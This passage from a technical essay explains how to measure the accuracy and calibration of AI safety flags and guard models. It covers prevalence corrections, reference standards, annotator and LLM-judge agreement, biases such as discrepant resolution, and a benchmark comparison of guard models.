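*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of correction methods so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. A correction cannot add separation between hazards and benign items, so a lower Brier score must come from better calibration, and any information a method destroys raises the score. In 832 two-class experiments with older kinds of models, no method was consistently better than leaving the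 scores alone. In 13 experiments with image classifiers, where the original scores were worse, the best method won more than 80% of its comparisons and the uncorrected scores won fewer than 20%.

Methods that replace scores with bin averages ranked well by ECE but poorly by Brier score. Choosing by ECE would have favored corrections that made the predictions worse overall. Platt scaling was among the best methods when applied to log-odds, but it often made the predictions worse when applied directly to the probabilities.

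That detail may help explain why Platt scaling did less well in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, where it improved the log-loss in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration, a related but more flexible method with three adjustable numbers, improved it in 67.1%. Strong models that were already well calibrated often got worse. Neither study included language models, so these rankings are only a starting point for a guard model, and a developer should keep the uncorrected scores as one of the candidates.

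A comparison between systems also has to fit each of them on the same kind of data. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a system that combines five scores from detectors of AI-generated images. In an earlier draft, they concluded that the best single detector, once recalibrated, was better than the combination. But they had recalibrated the detector on images like those in the test and fitted the combination on a different collection. When they refitted the combination on images like those in the test, it did slightly better than the detector.

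Their system also shows how a score can stop being usable as a probability. When four of the five scores were missing and the remaining detector classified the image as a real photograph, the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Its training data had no missing scores. A reliability diagram drawn from complete inputs would not reveal the problem.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

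Even a perfectly calibrated score is correct only at the prevalence for which it was calibrated. This matters for nearly every safety flag, because developers usually fit and test flags on data sets in which hazards are common. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same practice in medicine, where researchers over-represent a rare disease to get a more balanced data set.

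The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. A score of *s*, calibrated at a prevalence of *p*₀, means that the odds of a hazard are *s*/(1 − *s*), which already include the starting odds *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). If only the proportions of hazards and benign outputs differ in the new setting, dividing by the old starting odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

new odds = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

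If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set that is half hazards, it corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a case with that score is a hazard. The starting odds in that set are 1 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by 9. At a prevalence of 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 99. The corrected probability is 9/108, or about 8.3%.

| Score on the half-hazard test set | Probability at 1% prevalence | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
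|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |

An operator can correct the threshold instead of the scores. If the scores were calibrated on data in which half the outputs were hazards, but the actual prevalence is 1%, the 5% cut-off from the earlier example corresponds to a score of 0.84. Applying a threshold of 0.05 to the uncorrected scores would flag even outputs that resemble benign ones far more than hazards.

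The correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every score. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, that amount is 4.6. The correction therefore changes only the intercept and keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here that score has to become 0.01.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, confirmed this on 30 medical imaging tasks. They developed classifiers on one mix of classes and tested them on others, with an imbalance of up to 10 to 1. The calibration error grew with the difference in prevalence, and temperature scaling did not prevent it. A correction with an intercept, fitted with weights for the new prevalence, kept the error close to zero. It required an estimate of that prevalence but no new labelled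 images. On the tasks with two classes, it reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by 25% on average. Safety flags often face a much larger change than 10 to 1, so leaving their scores uncorrected should do more damage.

The correction depends on knowing the new prevalence. If hazards make up 2% of traffic instead of 1%, the 0.9 in the example becomes 15.5% instead of 8.3%. Saerens and colleagues' algorithm estimates the prevalence from unlabelled traffic. It corrects all the scores using an initial guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) notes that this method assumes calibrated scores, but found it very competitive once the scores had been suitably recalibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental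 Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) updates the estimate after each item instead and reports better results on two standard collections of small images. Neither result shows that such methods work at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, where slightly overstating the risk of each ordinary output could add up to more than all the real hazards.

The correction also magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. Suppose a system states 0.999 on the half-hazard test set when the true probability is 0.99. The error is less than one percentage point and hardly affects the ECE, but at 1% prevalence the stated score corrects to 91% and the true one to 50%. Detecting the error on the test set means distinguishing one benign output in a thousand from ten in a thousand, which takes on the order of a thousand labelled outputs with scores in that narrow range. Labelling high-scoring outputs from real traffic is a more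 direct check, since a few dozen are enough to tell 91% from 50%.

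## How the ground truth is settled

The calculations so far assume we know the true labels. A laboratory can check a tuberculosis label by growing the bacteria from a patient's sample, but no laboratory procedure can show that a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user was hazardous. A psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Someone who knows the subject has to read the reply and decide whether it breaks the written policy.

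The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. If the standard combines several methods, the rule for combining them is part of it. Where no standard exists, the guidance says experts may be able to construct one, but they should do so independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. For a safety flag, this means writing the policy, choosing the readers and setting the rule for resolving their disagreements before anyone looks at the flag's results.

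### Choosing a reference standard

| Standard | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | One reading per item | One person's habits count as the truth |
| Majority vote | Three or more readings per item | Readers share a blind spot, or false hazards swamp the real ones |
| Expert panel with an arbiter | Several expert readings, plus the arbiter's time | One person decides the hardest items |
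| Label fixed by construction | Very little per item | The text does not turn out as its author intended |
| Later outcome | Months or years of follow-up | Harm has other causes, and a timely response may prevent it |
| Stronger language model as judge | Little per item | The judge and the flag make the same mistakes |

When hazards are rare, labellers have to read for a long time to find each one. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers without AI assistance took an average of 54 seconds to label a passage of roughly 600 characters. At that speed, three people who each read the same 10,000 outputs would spend about 450 hours in total, and at 1% prevalence there would be only 100 hazards to find.

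A single annotator is cheaper, but every mistake they make becomes part of the ground truth. Walter and Irwig describe the temptation to assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, which biases the measured error rates of everyone else. Likewise, if a safety flag were right and the annotator wrong, the evaluation would record a false alarm or a miss for the flag.

Majority voting removes many individual mistakes. Suppose three readers each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote catches 97.2% of hazards and wrongly marks only 0.7% of benign outputs. But if 100 of 10,000 outputs are hazards, the vote marks about 97 hazards and 72 benign outputs, so more than 40% of the outputs labeled hazardous in the reference are benign. Voting also increases errors on a class that readers usually get wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting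 Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small language model that accepted 79% of the items it should have rejected. A majority vote of three independent ratings with that error rate would accept 88% of them.

An arbiter can settle the cases that voting leaves open. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 items, and two of three agreed on 113. The psychologist's rating settled the one remaining item.

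A label fixed by construction comes from how the item was made. This works well when the label describes a text's origin, as with the web pages from before 2022 that served as human-written examples. It works less well when the label describes danger. Bentley and colleagues told language models to play users at a set level of suicide risk, but clinicians who read the conversations assigned that level only 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinicians saw less risk than the models had been told to portray. An evaluator who treated the assigned level as the truth would count some sensible decisions not to flag as misses.

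Later outcomes are rarely a practical way to judge safety flags, though they seem more objective and the FDA allows clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that a reassuring reply might delay treatment for years, which nobody can see when rating the reply. Outcomes also make a flag that worked look like a false alarm if the user gets help and comes to no harm.

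### Percent agreement and kappa

When no independent check is possible, evaluators usually ask whether their readers agree. *Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two readers give the same label. If two readers each mark 100 of the same 10,000 outputs as hazards, but only 20 outputs are marked by both, their percent agreement is 98.4%.

| | Reviewer B: hazard | Reviewer B: benign |
|---|---|---|
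| Reviewer A: hazard | 20 | 80 |
| Reviewer A: benign | 80 | 9,820 |

They agree on 98.4% of the outputs, although each confirms only one in five of the other's hazards. Two people who marked 100 outputs each at random would be expected to agree on 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could gain over it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

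Kappa here is (0.984 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had marked half of the outputs as hazards, the same 98.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.97.

Kappa also depends on prevalence, which makes it hard to compare between studies. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio language models refuse harmful requests, checked its LLM judge against people on 500 responses. The people called 186 responses unsafe. The judge missed three of those and raised 43 false alarms, so agreement was 90.8% and kappa was 0.81, which is usually considered very good. If the judge kept the same error rates on traffic with 1% hazards, agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would be 0.11, and only about 7% of the outputs it flagged would be hazards. Reporting agreement separately for hazards and benign items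 is therefore more informative. In the example of the two reviewers, these figures are 20% and 99.2%.

### How far experts agree about AI outputs

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental-health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. OpenAI doesn't report kappa, which depends on how many responses the clinicians found undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they found half of the responses undesirable, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they found a fifth undesirable. If each response has a right answer, and the clinicians are equally accurate and err independently, each would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time.

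Jafari and colleagues found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session on using the scales consistently. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers considered anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention-deficit disorder. As can happen with kappa, the correlation may be low partly because there was little real variation to detect, since four capable chatbots may write responses of similar quality.

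But some of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on the scale for whether a response was clear about the chatbot's limits. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

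The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists did. Their *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.77. They all worked for Spring Health, which developed the benchmark under study, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave crisis resources, while the psychiatrists gave broad scores for qualities like empathy. The specific questions probably explain much of the difference in agreement. Even so, when two clinicians disagreed, most commonly one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

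Agreement can be higher outside mental-health counselling. The three physicians who labelled the Medicaid messages reached a kappa of 0.82. But short prompts are not always easy to label. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety data set, and matched the original label on 72.5% of them. They disagreed with the original label more often when prompts were written to disguise their purpose. They judged 18.7% of these prompts harmful when the original label was safe, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts.

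### Language models as the reference

LLM judges used as the reference can label thousands of outputs cheaply, and on average they can look as reliable as people. Bentley and colleagues tested four judges, whose agreement with the clinicians' consensus had an alpha between 0.77 and 0.82. But the judges detected only 77% to 85% of the behaviours that the consensus rated as having high potential for harm. Running the same judge again does little to correct these misses, since five runs of one model agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.92 to 0.98).

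Other judges' errors have mainly been false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied whether giving an AI agent a memory of earlier tasks makes it less safe. A human annotator checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses, each with one response written with the memory and one without.

| Responses | Unsafe according to the human | Unsafe according to the judge | Judge's false-alarm rate |
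|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 83 (9.7%) | 114 (13.3%) | 4.5% |
| With memory | 177 (20.7%) | 287 (33.6%) | 16.5% |

Memory raised the unsafe share by 11 percentage points according to the human's labels, but by 20 according to the judge's. The judge's figure was higher because the judge made more false alarms when the agent had a memory. Fiedler found a similar problem with the biology answers, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates for one agent apply to another.

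Judges' accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising explicit violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy can fall towards chance on outputs unlike those their developers validated them on.

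A judge's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *MUSE* (2026), a safety-testing platform, kappa on one division of the scale was 0.61 between judge and human and 0.56 between two humans. On another division, it was 0.57 between judge and human and 0.69 between the humans. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and an LLM judged 100 counselling dialogues. The LLM agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is as high when nearly every case is harmful as when almost none is. Most of these dialogues were presumably harmful, because they came from categories of unsafe counselling.

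None of these comparisons measures accuracy if the annotators are sometimes wrong. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, sensitivity calculated from imperfect human labels measures only the judge's agreement with the annotator.

### Whether to vote disagreement away

Majority voting assumes that each conversation has a correct label and that disagreement between readers is error. If one of three readers misses a line in a long conversation, the other two can outvote that reader. Under this assumption, more readers, clearer instructions and an arbiter all bring the label closer to the truth.

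Jafari and colleagues argue that expert disagreement can reflect different but defensible ideas of good care. Averaging one psychiatrist's 4 with another's 2 gives a 3, a rating neither believes is right. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication because it would require one expert to give up a clinical philosophy, and they worry that long discussions produce conformity rather than accuracy. They recommend asking experts to state their approach beforehand and keeping their ratings separate. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard model, takes the simpler approach of giving items with split votes a third label, "Borderline", in its training data.

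Readers can settle some of these disputes by checking the reply against the operator's policy, without deciding which psychiatrist has better judgment. If the policy requires a chatbot to remind users that it is an AI, any careful reader can check whether it did. Somebody still has to choose that rule, and no rule that simple exists for many replies about suicide. Disagreement about how to apply the policy is mostly noise, unlike disagreement about what it should require.

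How the ground truth is settled can change a flag's measured sensitivity more than a new version of the software would. Suppose three readers label a set of outputs as follows.

| Votes for "hazard" | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 60 | 57 |
| 2 of 3 | 40 | 24 |
| 1 of 3 | 60 | 18 |

If a majority vote among readers decides which outputs are hazards, there are 100 hazards and the flag catches 81% of them. It catches 95% if only unanimous hazards count, and 62% if one vote is enough. Weighting each output by its share of hazard votes gives 74%. A flag usually does best on the blatant cases that readers agree about, so dropping contested outputs tends to raise its measured sensitivity.

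### The effect of an imperfect standard

Suppose a flag makes no mistakes, and an evaluator compares it with a reference standard that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are hazards. The reference correctly labels 90 of them, but it also labels 1% of the 9,900 benign outputs as hazards, which adds 99. The evaluator therefore counts 189 hazards. The flag marked 90 of these, so its apparent sensitivity is 90/189, or 48%.

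In general, write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, with the subscript *F* for the flag and *R* for the reference. If the two make independent errors once the true label is fixed, then

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × Se*F* × Se*R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp*F*)(1 − Sp*R*)] / [*p* × Se*R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp*R*)]

The next table applies this to the perfect flag and to the running flag, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

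| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity of the perfect flag | Apparent sensitivity of the running flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 45.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Errors in the reference hardly matter on a balanced test set, but at 1% prevalence they make a perfect flag look almost the same as one that misses a tenth of all hazards. In the bottom row, the worse flag looks better because nearly all of the supposed hazards are benign outputs that the reference mislabelled. The worse flag raises false alarms on 5% of these outputs, and those count as correct detections.

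*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows the same pattern for medical tests, where low prevalence mostly distorts the measured sensitivity and high prevalence mostly distorts the measured specificity. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* adds that the Matthews correlation coefficient of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity can fall almost to zero when the reference is imperfect and one class is rare.

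*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) includes data that show the effect. Two groups of people had both the Mantoux test, then the standard skin test for tuberculosis, and the newer Tine test. In a sanatorium, the Tine test was positive for 887 of the 918 people with a positive Mantoux result (97%). In a school district, where the disease was rare, it was positive for only 14 of 18 (78%). The Tine test may have worked just as well in the school district, because a larger share of the positive Mantoux results there would have been false.

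If the evaluator knows the reference's error rates, a correction is possible. With *a* for the share of outputs that both the flag and the reference mark, *f* for the share flagged and *r* for the share that the reference marks, independent errors give

Se*F* = [*a* − *f*(1 − Sp*R*)] / [*r* − (1 − Sp*R*)]

For the perfect flag at 1% prevalence, this is (0.009 − 0.0001)/(0.0189 − 0.01), which gives the correct 100%. But if the evaluator puts the reference's specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the answer falls to 90%, and at 98.9% it rises to an impossible 113%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two established corrections of this type, both of which need the standard's sensitivity and specificity as inputs.

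### When the flag and the reference share errors

When the reference's errors are independent of the flag's, they usually make a good flag look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better. Suppose 70 of 100 hazards use plain language and 30 use coded language, and both the flag and the reference catch all of the plain ones and none of the coded ones. The flag then appears to catch every hazard, although its true sensitivity is 70%, and comparing the two sets of verdicts cannot reveal the 30 hazards that both missed.

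A new test's measured sensitivity can be too high even when its errors only partly overlap with those of the reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the reference catches half of all cases and has no false positives. The new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients.

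The main objection to judging one language model by another is that their errors may be related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that language models share training text, synthetic data and alignment methods, so their errors can depend on one another in arbitrary ways. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set, labels chatbot responses by a majority vote of three language models, chosen partly because their labels closely matched those of an existing guard model, WildGuard. A flag that repeats WildGuard's mistakes could therefore score better against those labels than one that corrects them.

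Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, propose sending critical verdicts to a human when several evaluators disagree. This directs human attention to visibly uncertain cases but cannot catch errors that all the evaluators share.

### How a study can favour its own flag

Even good reviewers produce biased labels if they see the flag's verdict first. Schroeder and colleagues tested this by having 410 crowdworkers label the themes in passages from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a language model. Workers who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when the researchers used these labels as the truth. Workers took 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come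 from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

A flag can also directly determine some of the reference labels it is scored against. If two reviewers disagree on 40 outputs and the evaluator uses the flag to break the ties, the flag automatically counts as correct on all 40. The FDA rejects any comparison procedure that uses the new test's result, even if only to decide whether to run another test.

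The most tempting mistake is to re-review only the items on which the flag and the original label disagree. Medical researchers call this *discrepant resolution*. In the FDA's worked example, 51 of 220 people have a disease, and a new test finds 44 of those 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The researchers first compare the new test with an imperfect older one, and the two disagree on nine people. A perfect third test agrees with the new test in eight of those cases, so the researchers correct the older test's labels. After this correction, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 sick people, or 97.8%.

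The mistake is that nobody rechecked the cases where the two original tests agreed. Six sick people tested negative on both and are still counted as healthy, and one healthy person tested positive on both and is still counted as sick. Rechecking only the disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would tend to raise the new test's apparent agreement.

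Developers of guard models do something similar. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a structured review of its guard's remaining failures on public benchmarks found that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspects a sample of its guard's errors and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Both may well be right, given how often annotators dispute such labels. But a benchmark with many wrong labels will also have some on prompts that the guard appeared to get right, and correcting those would lower the guard's score.

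The practice also survives in medicine. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes agreement on positive samples as having "improved" to 95.3% after retesting of the discrepant results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes the sounder course: a laboratory that did not know the original results retested the disagreements, and the researchers reported the outcome without changing the main table. To get an unbiased sensitivity, they would also have to check at least a sample of the agreements against a true reference standard. (Reviewing only flagged items causes a related bias, because misses never reach a reviewer.)

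### Remedies and what they assume

Blinding is the simplest remedy. In *SARSteer*, annotators could not see which model had produced a response, which defence was in use or what the judge had decided. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of joint labelling by people and language models, annotators see the model's answer only after making an initial judgement. An expert then re-annotates a subset chosen for its disagreements, so blinding at the start does not prevent selective review later. Blinding also does not help if the reviewers and the flag miss the same hazards for the same reason.

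Restricting the analysis to unanimous items gives cleaner labels, but the result applies only to clear cases. In Bentley and colleagues' study, this restriction would remove a quarter of the items. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. For unclear test results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. An evaluator could do the same with contested labels and report both figures.

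*Latent class models* do without a reference standard. They treat the true label as unknown and look for the error rates and prevalence that best explain the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. Hui and Walter showed when two tests are enough. Each person gets one of four combinations of results, so each population provides three independent proportions, and two populations provide six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. A solution requires that

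- the two tests make independent errors once the true label is fixed,
- each test has the same error rates in both populations,
- the prevalence differs between the populations, and
- the tests do better than chance.

For the tuberculosis data, the model estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium. It also estimated that the Tine test missed 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.3% that the sanatorium study had found among 362 patients with culture-confirmed disease. This check is important because the model uses all six proportions to estimate six unknowns, which leaves no data for testing its assumptions. The two tests may not be independent here either, because both measure a reaction in the skin.

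An evaluator could apply the method to a guard model and a human reader, using ordinary traffic as one population and user-reported conversations as the other. But the assumption that each has the same error rates in both populations would be doubtful, because reported conversations probably contain more blatant hazards.

With three or more raters, one population can be enough to estimate each rater's error rates. A method that goes back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979 starts with provisional labels, such as majority votes, and uses them to estimate those rates. It then recalculates the probability that each item is a hazard, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This can improve on a simple majority vote. If three raters each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and the prevalence is 1%, an item flagged by two of them has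 only a 26% probability of being a hazard, even though a majority vote would label it one. An item flagged by all three has a 98% probability.

The method's weak point is its assumption that raters make errors independently. Suppose the three raters are two copies of one language model and a human. The copies always agree, so the method can fit the data perfectly by assuming that the language model is always right and the human is wrong whenever they disagree. When errors can depend on each other without limit, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* concludes that the data provide only a range of possible values. Modelling the dependence can help if its source is known. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* compared five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 samples. The best-fitting model allowed three tests based on the same technique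 to share errors. But the FDA cautions that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different sensitivities, so it recommends reporting results for a range of models.

If no reference standard exists or can be constructed, the FDA advises against using the words "sensitivity" and "specificity". The researcher does the same arithmetic but calls the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* with a named comparison method, and publishes the full two-by-two table. Predictive values can't be calculated because nobody knows who has the condition. So a guard model that flags 90% of the outputs an LLM judge labels unsafe has 90% positive agreement with that judge. That figure may be different on other traffic. In the FDA's example, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the prevalence drops from 23% to 7%, although neither test has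 changed.

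## What tests on assembled examples show

Most published error rates for safety flags come from test sets that researchers assembled by taking hazards from one source and benign items from another, often in equal numbers. Medical researchers call this a *two-gate* or case-control design, because sick and healthy people enter the study separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that researchers can estimate sensitivity from the sick people and specificity from the healthy ones, but can't directly estimate the predictive values. They used the design to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because the condition was rare.

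Safety researchers also test on assembled examples because hazards can be rare. If one output in 10,000 is a hazard, labellers would have to read about seven million outputs to find 700.

### Seven benchmarks in one format

Hu's *Safety-Flag* contains about 700 hazards and 700 benign items, drawn from seven older benchmarks that each supplied 198 to 200 items. XSTest, for example, supplied both unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and ToxiGen supplied statements about groups of people. Hu kept the two halves roughly equal so that a model could not score well by flagging everything.

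Six general-purpose language models judged all the items. Each chose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag", and Hu used the probabilities of the two letters as the score. Four guard models also judged the items, each using its own format. Hu left one benchmark out of the guards' results because its subject, everyday morality, is outside their purpose.

| System | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
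|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

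Llama flags 85% of the benign items, while OLMo misses 54% of the hazards. Accuracy can hide such differences. Gemma and the smaller Qwen are only about three percentage points apart in accuracy, but Qwen misses more than three times as many hazards. The averages also combine results that vary widely across datasets. OLMo misses 94% of the hazards from BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses, and 16% of those from XSTest.

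Part of this comes from the wording of the question. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks after swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On the morality items, OLMo had missed 80% of the wrong actions and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. The error rates hardly changed when Hu repeated runs with different random seeds, but repeating runs doesn't show how much the results depend on the prompt. The 85% applies to Llama with one particular prompt, so an operator who writes a different one needs to measure again.

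The labels are imperfect too. Hu had two newer language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. They mostly agreed with the original labels, with overall kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis items, the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61. The models disagreed with four or five of the 25 labels there, but agreed closely with each other. The labels may be wrong, or both models may apply the policy differently from the annotators. In either case, a flag that agreed with these models would be marked wrong on 16% to 20% of these Aegis items.

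### Guards and general models compared

On the benchmarks that both groups judged, the general models had an average false-alarm rate of 33%, and all four guards had lower rates. Without Llama, the general models' average falls to about 23%, which is still higher than any guard's rate. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same name.

Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the hazards and ShieldGemma missed half. Hu points out that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the hazards were outside its scope. Its threshold may also have contributed to the misses. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested a smaller ShieldGemma on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with safe and unsafe responses. Its scores ranked the hazards well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. But its *F1*,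 the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5, which implies that it caught roughly one hazard in six. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Comparing the guards at the same false-alarm rate would separate the two explanations, and Hu has released the item-level scores needed to do this.

Hu also calculates which general model would be cheapest to use. With *p* for prevalence and λ for the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm,

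cost per item = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + *p* × λ × miss rate

Hu finds OLMo the best choice when at most 5% of items are hazards, but that result depends on leaving out the option of flagging nothing. At 1% prevalence, with a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the loss per item is 0.151 for OLMo, 0.193 for the larger Qwen and 0.100 for flagging nothing. With that option included, OLMo is never the best choice. It beats flagging nothing only when λ times the odds of a hazard exceeds 0.21, and Qwen already has a lower loss than OLMo from 0.19 upwards.

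### What one temperature can and cannot correct

The general models were overconfident. According to Hu, on average they gave their verdicts a 94% probability of being right, but only 74% were right. The ECE in the table measures this gap between confidence and accuracy.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the expected calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Hu concludes that an operator can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on a validation set. This is true only if hazards are as common in the validation set as in the operator's traffic.

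The larger Qwen shows how much the difference matters. On the balanced items, 83% of its flags are hazards, as are 10% of the items it leaves alone. Suppose that recalibration works perfectly, so the average hazard score is 0.83 for flagged items and 0.10 for the rest. If prevalence drops to 1% and the error rates stay the same, only 4.7% of the flags are hazards, and about 0.1% of the other items. The flagged items make up 19% of the total, so the ECE for hazard probabilities rises from zero to at least

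0.19 × (0.83 − 0.05) + 0.81 × (0.10 − 0.001) ≈ 0.23

No temperature can repair this, because the scores need a new intercept.

Hu also reports the ECE separately for hazards and benign items, and describes Llama as almost perfectly calibrated on hazards (0.030) and badly miscalibrated on benign items (0.730). These figures mostly reflect Llama's error rates. Llama classifies 15% of the benign items correctly, and its confidence in the more probable of two verdicts is always at least 50%, so its ECE on those items is at least 0.35 at any temperature. As with the solar-flare forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated system would show a large error when the ECE is computed on items from only one true class.

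A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's more confident verdicts are reliable. The larger Qwen and OLMo models have almost the same ECE (0.126 and 0.127). Hu sorted each model's verdicts by confidence and kept the more confident half. In that half, 4.4% of Qwen's verdicts were wrong, compared with 24.7% of OLMo's.

### Whether calibration survives a change of data set

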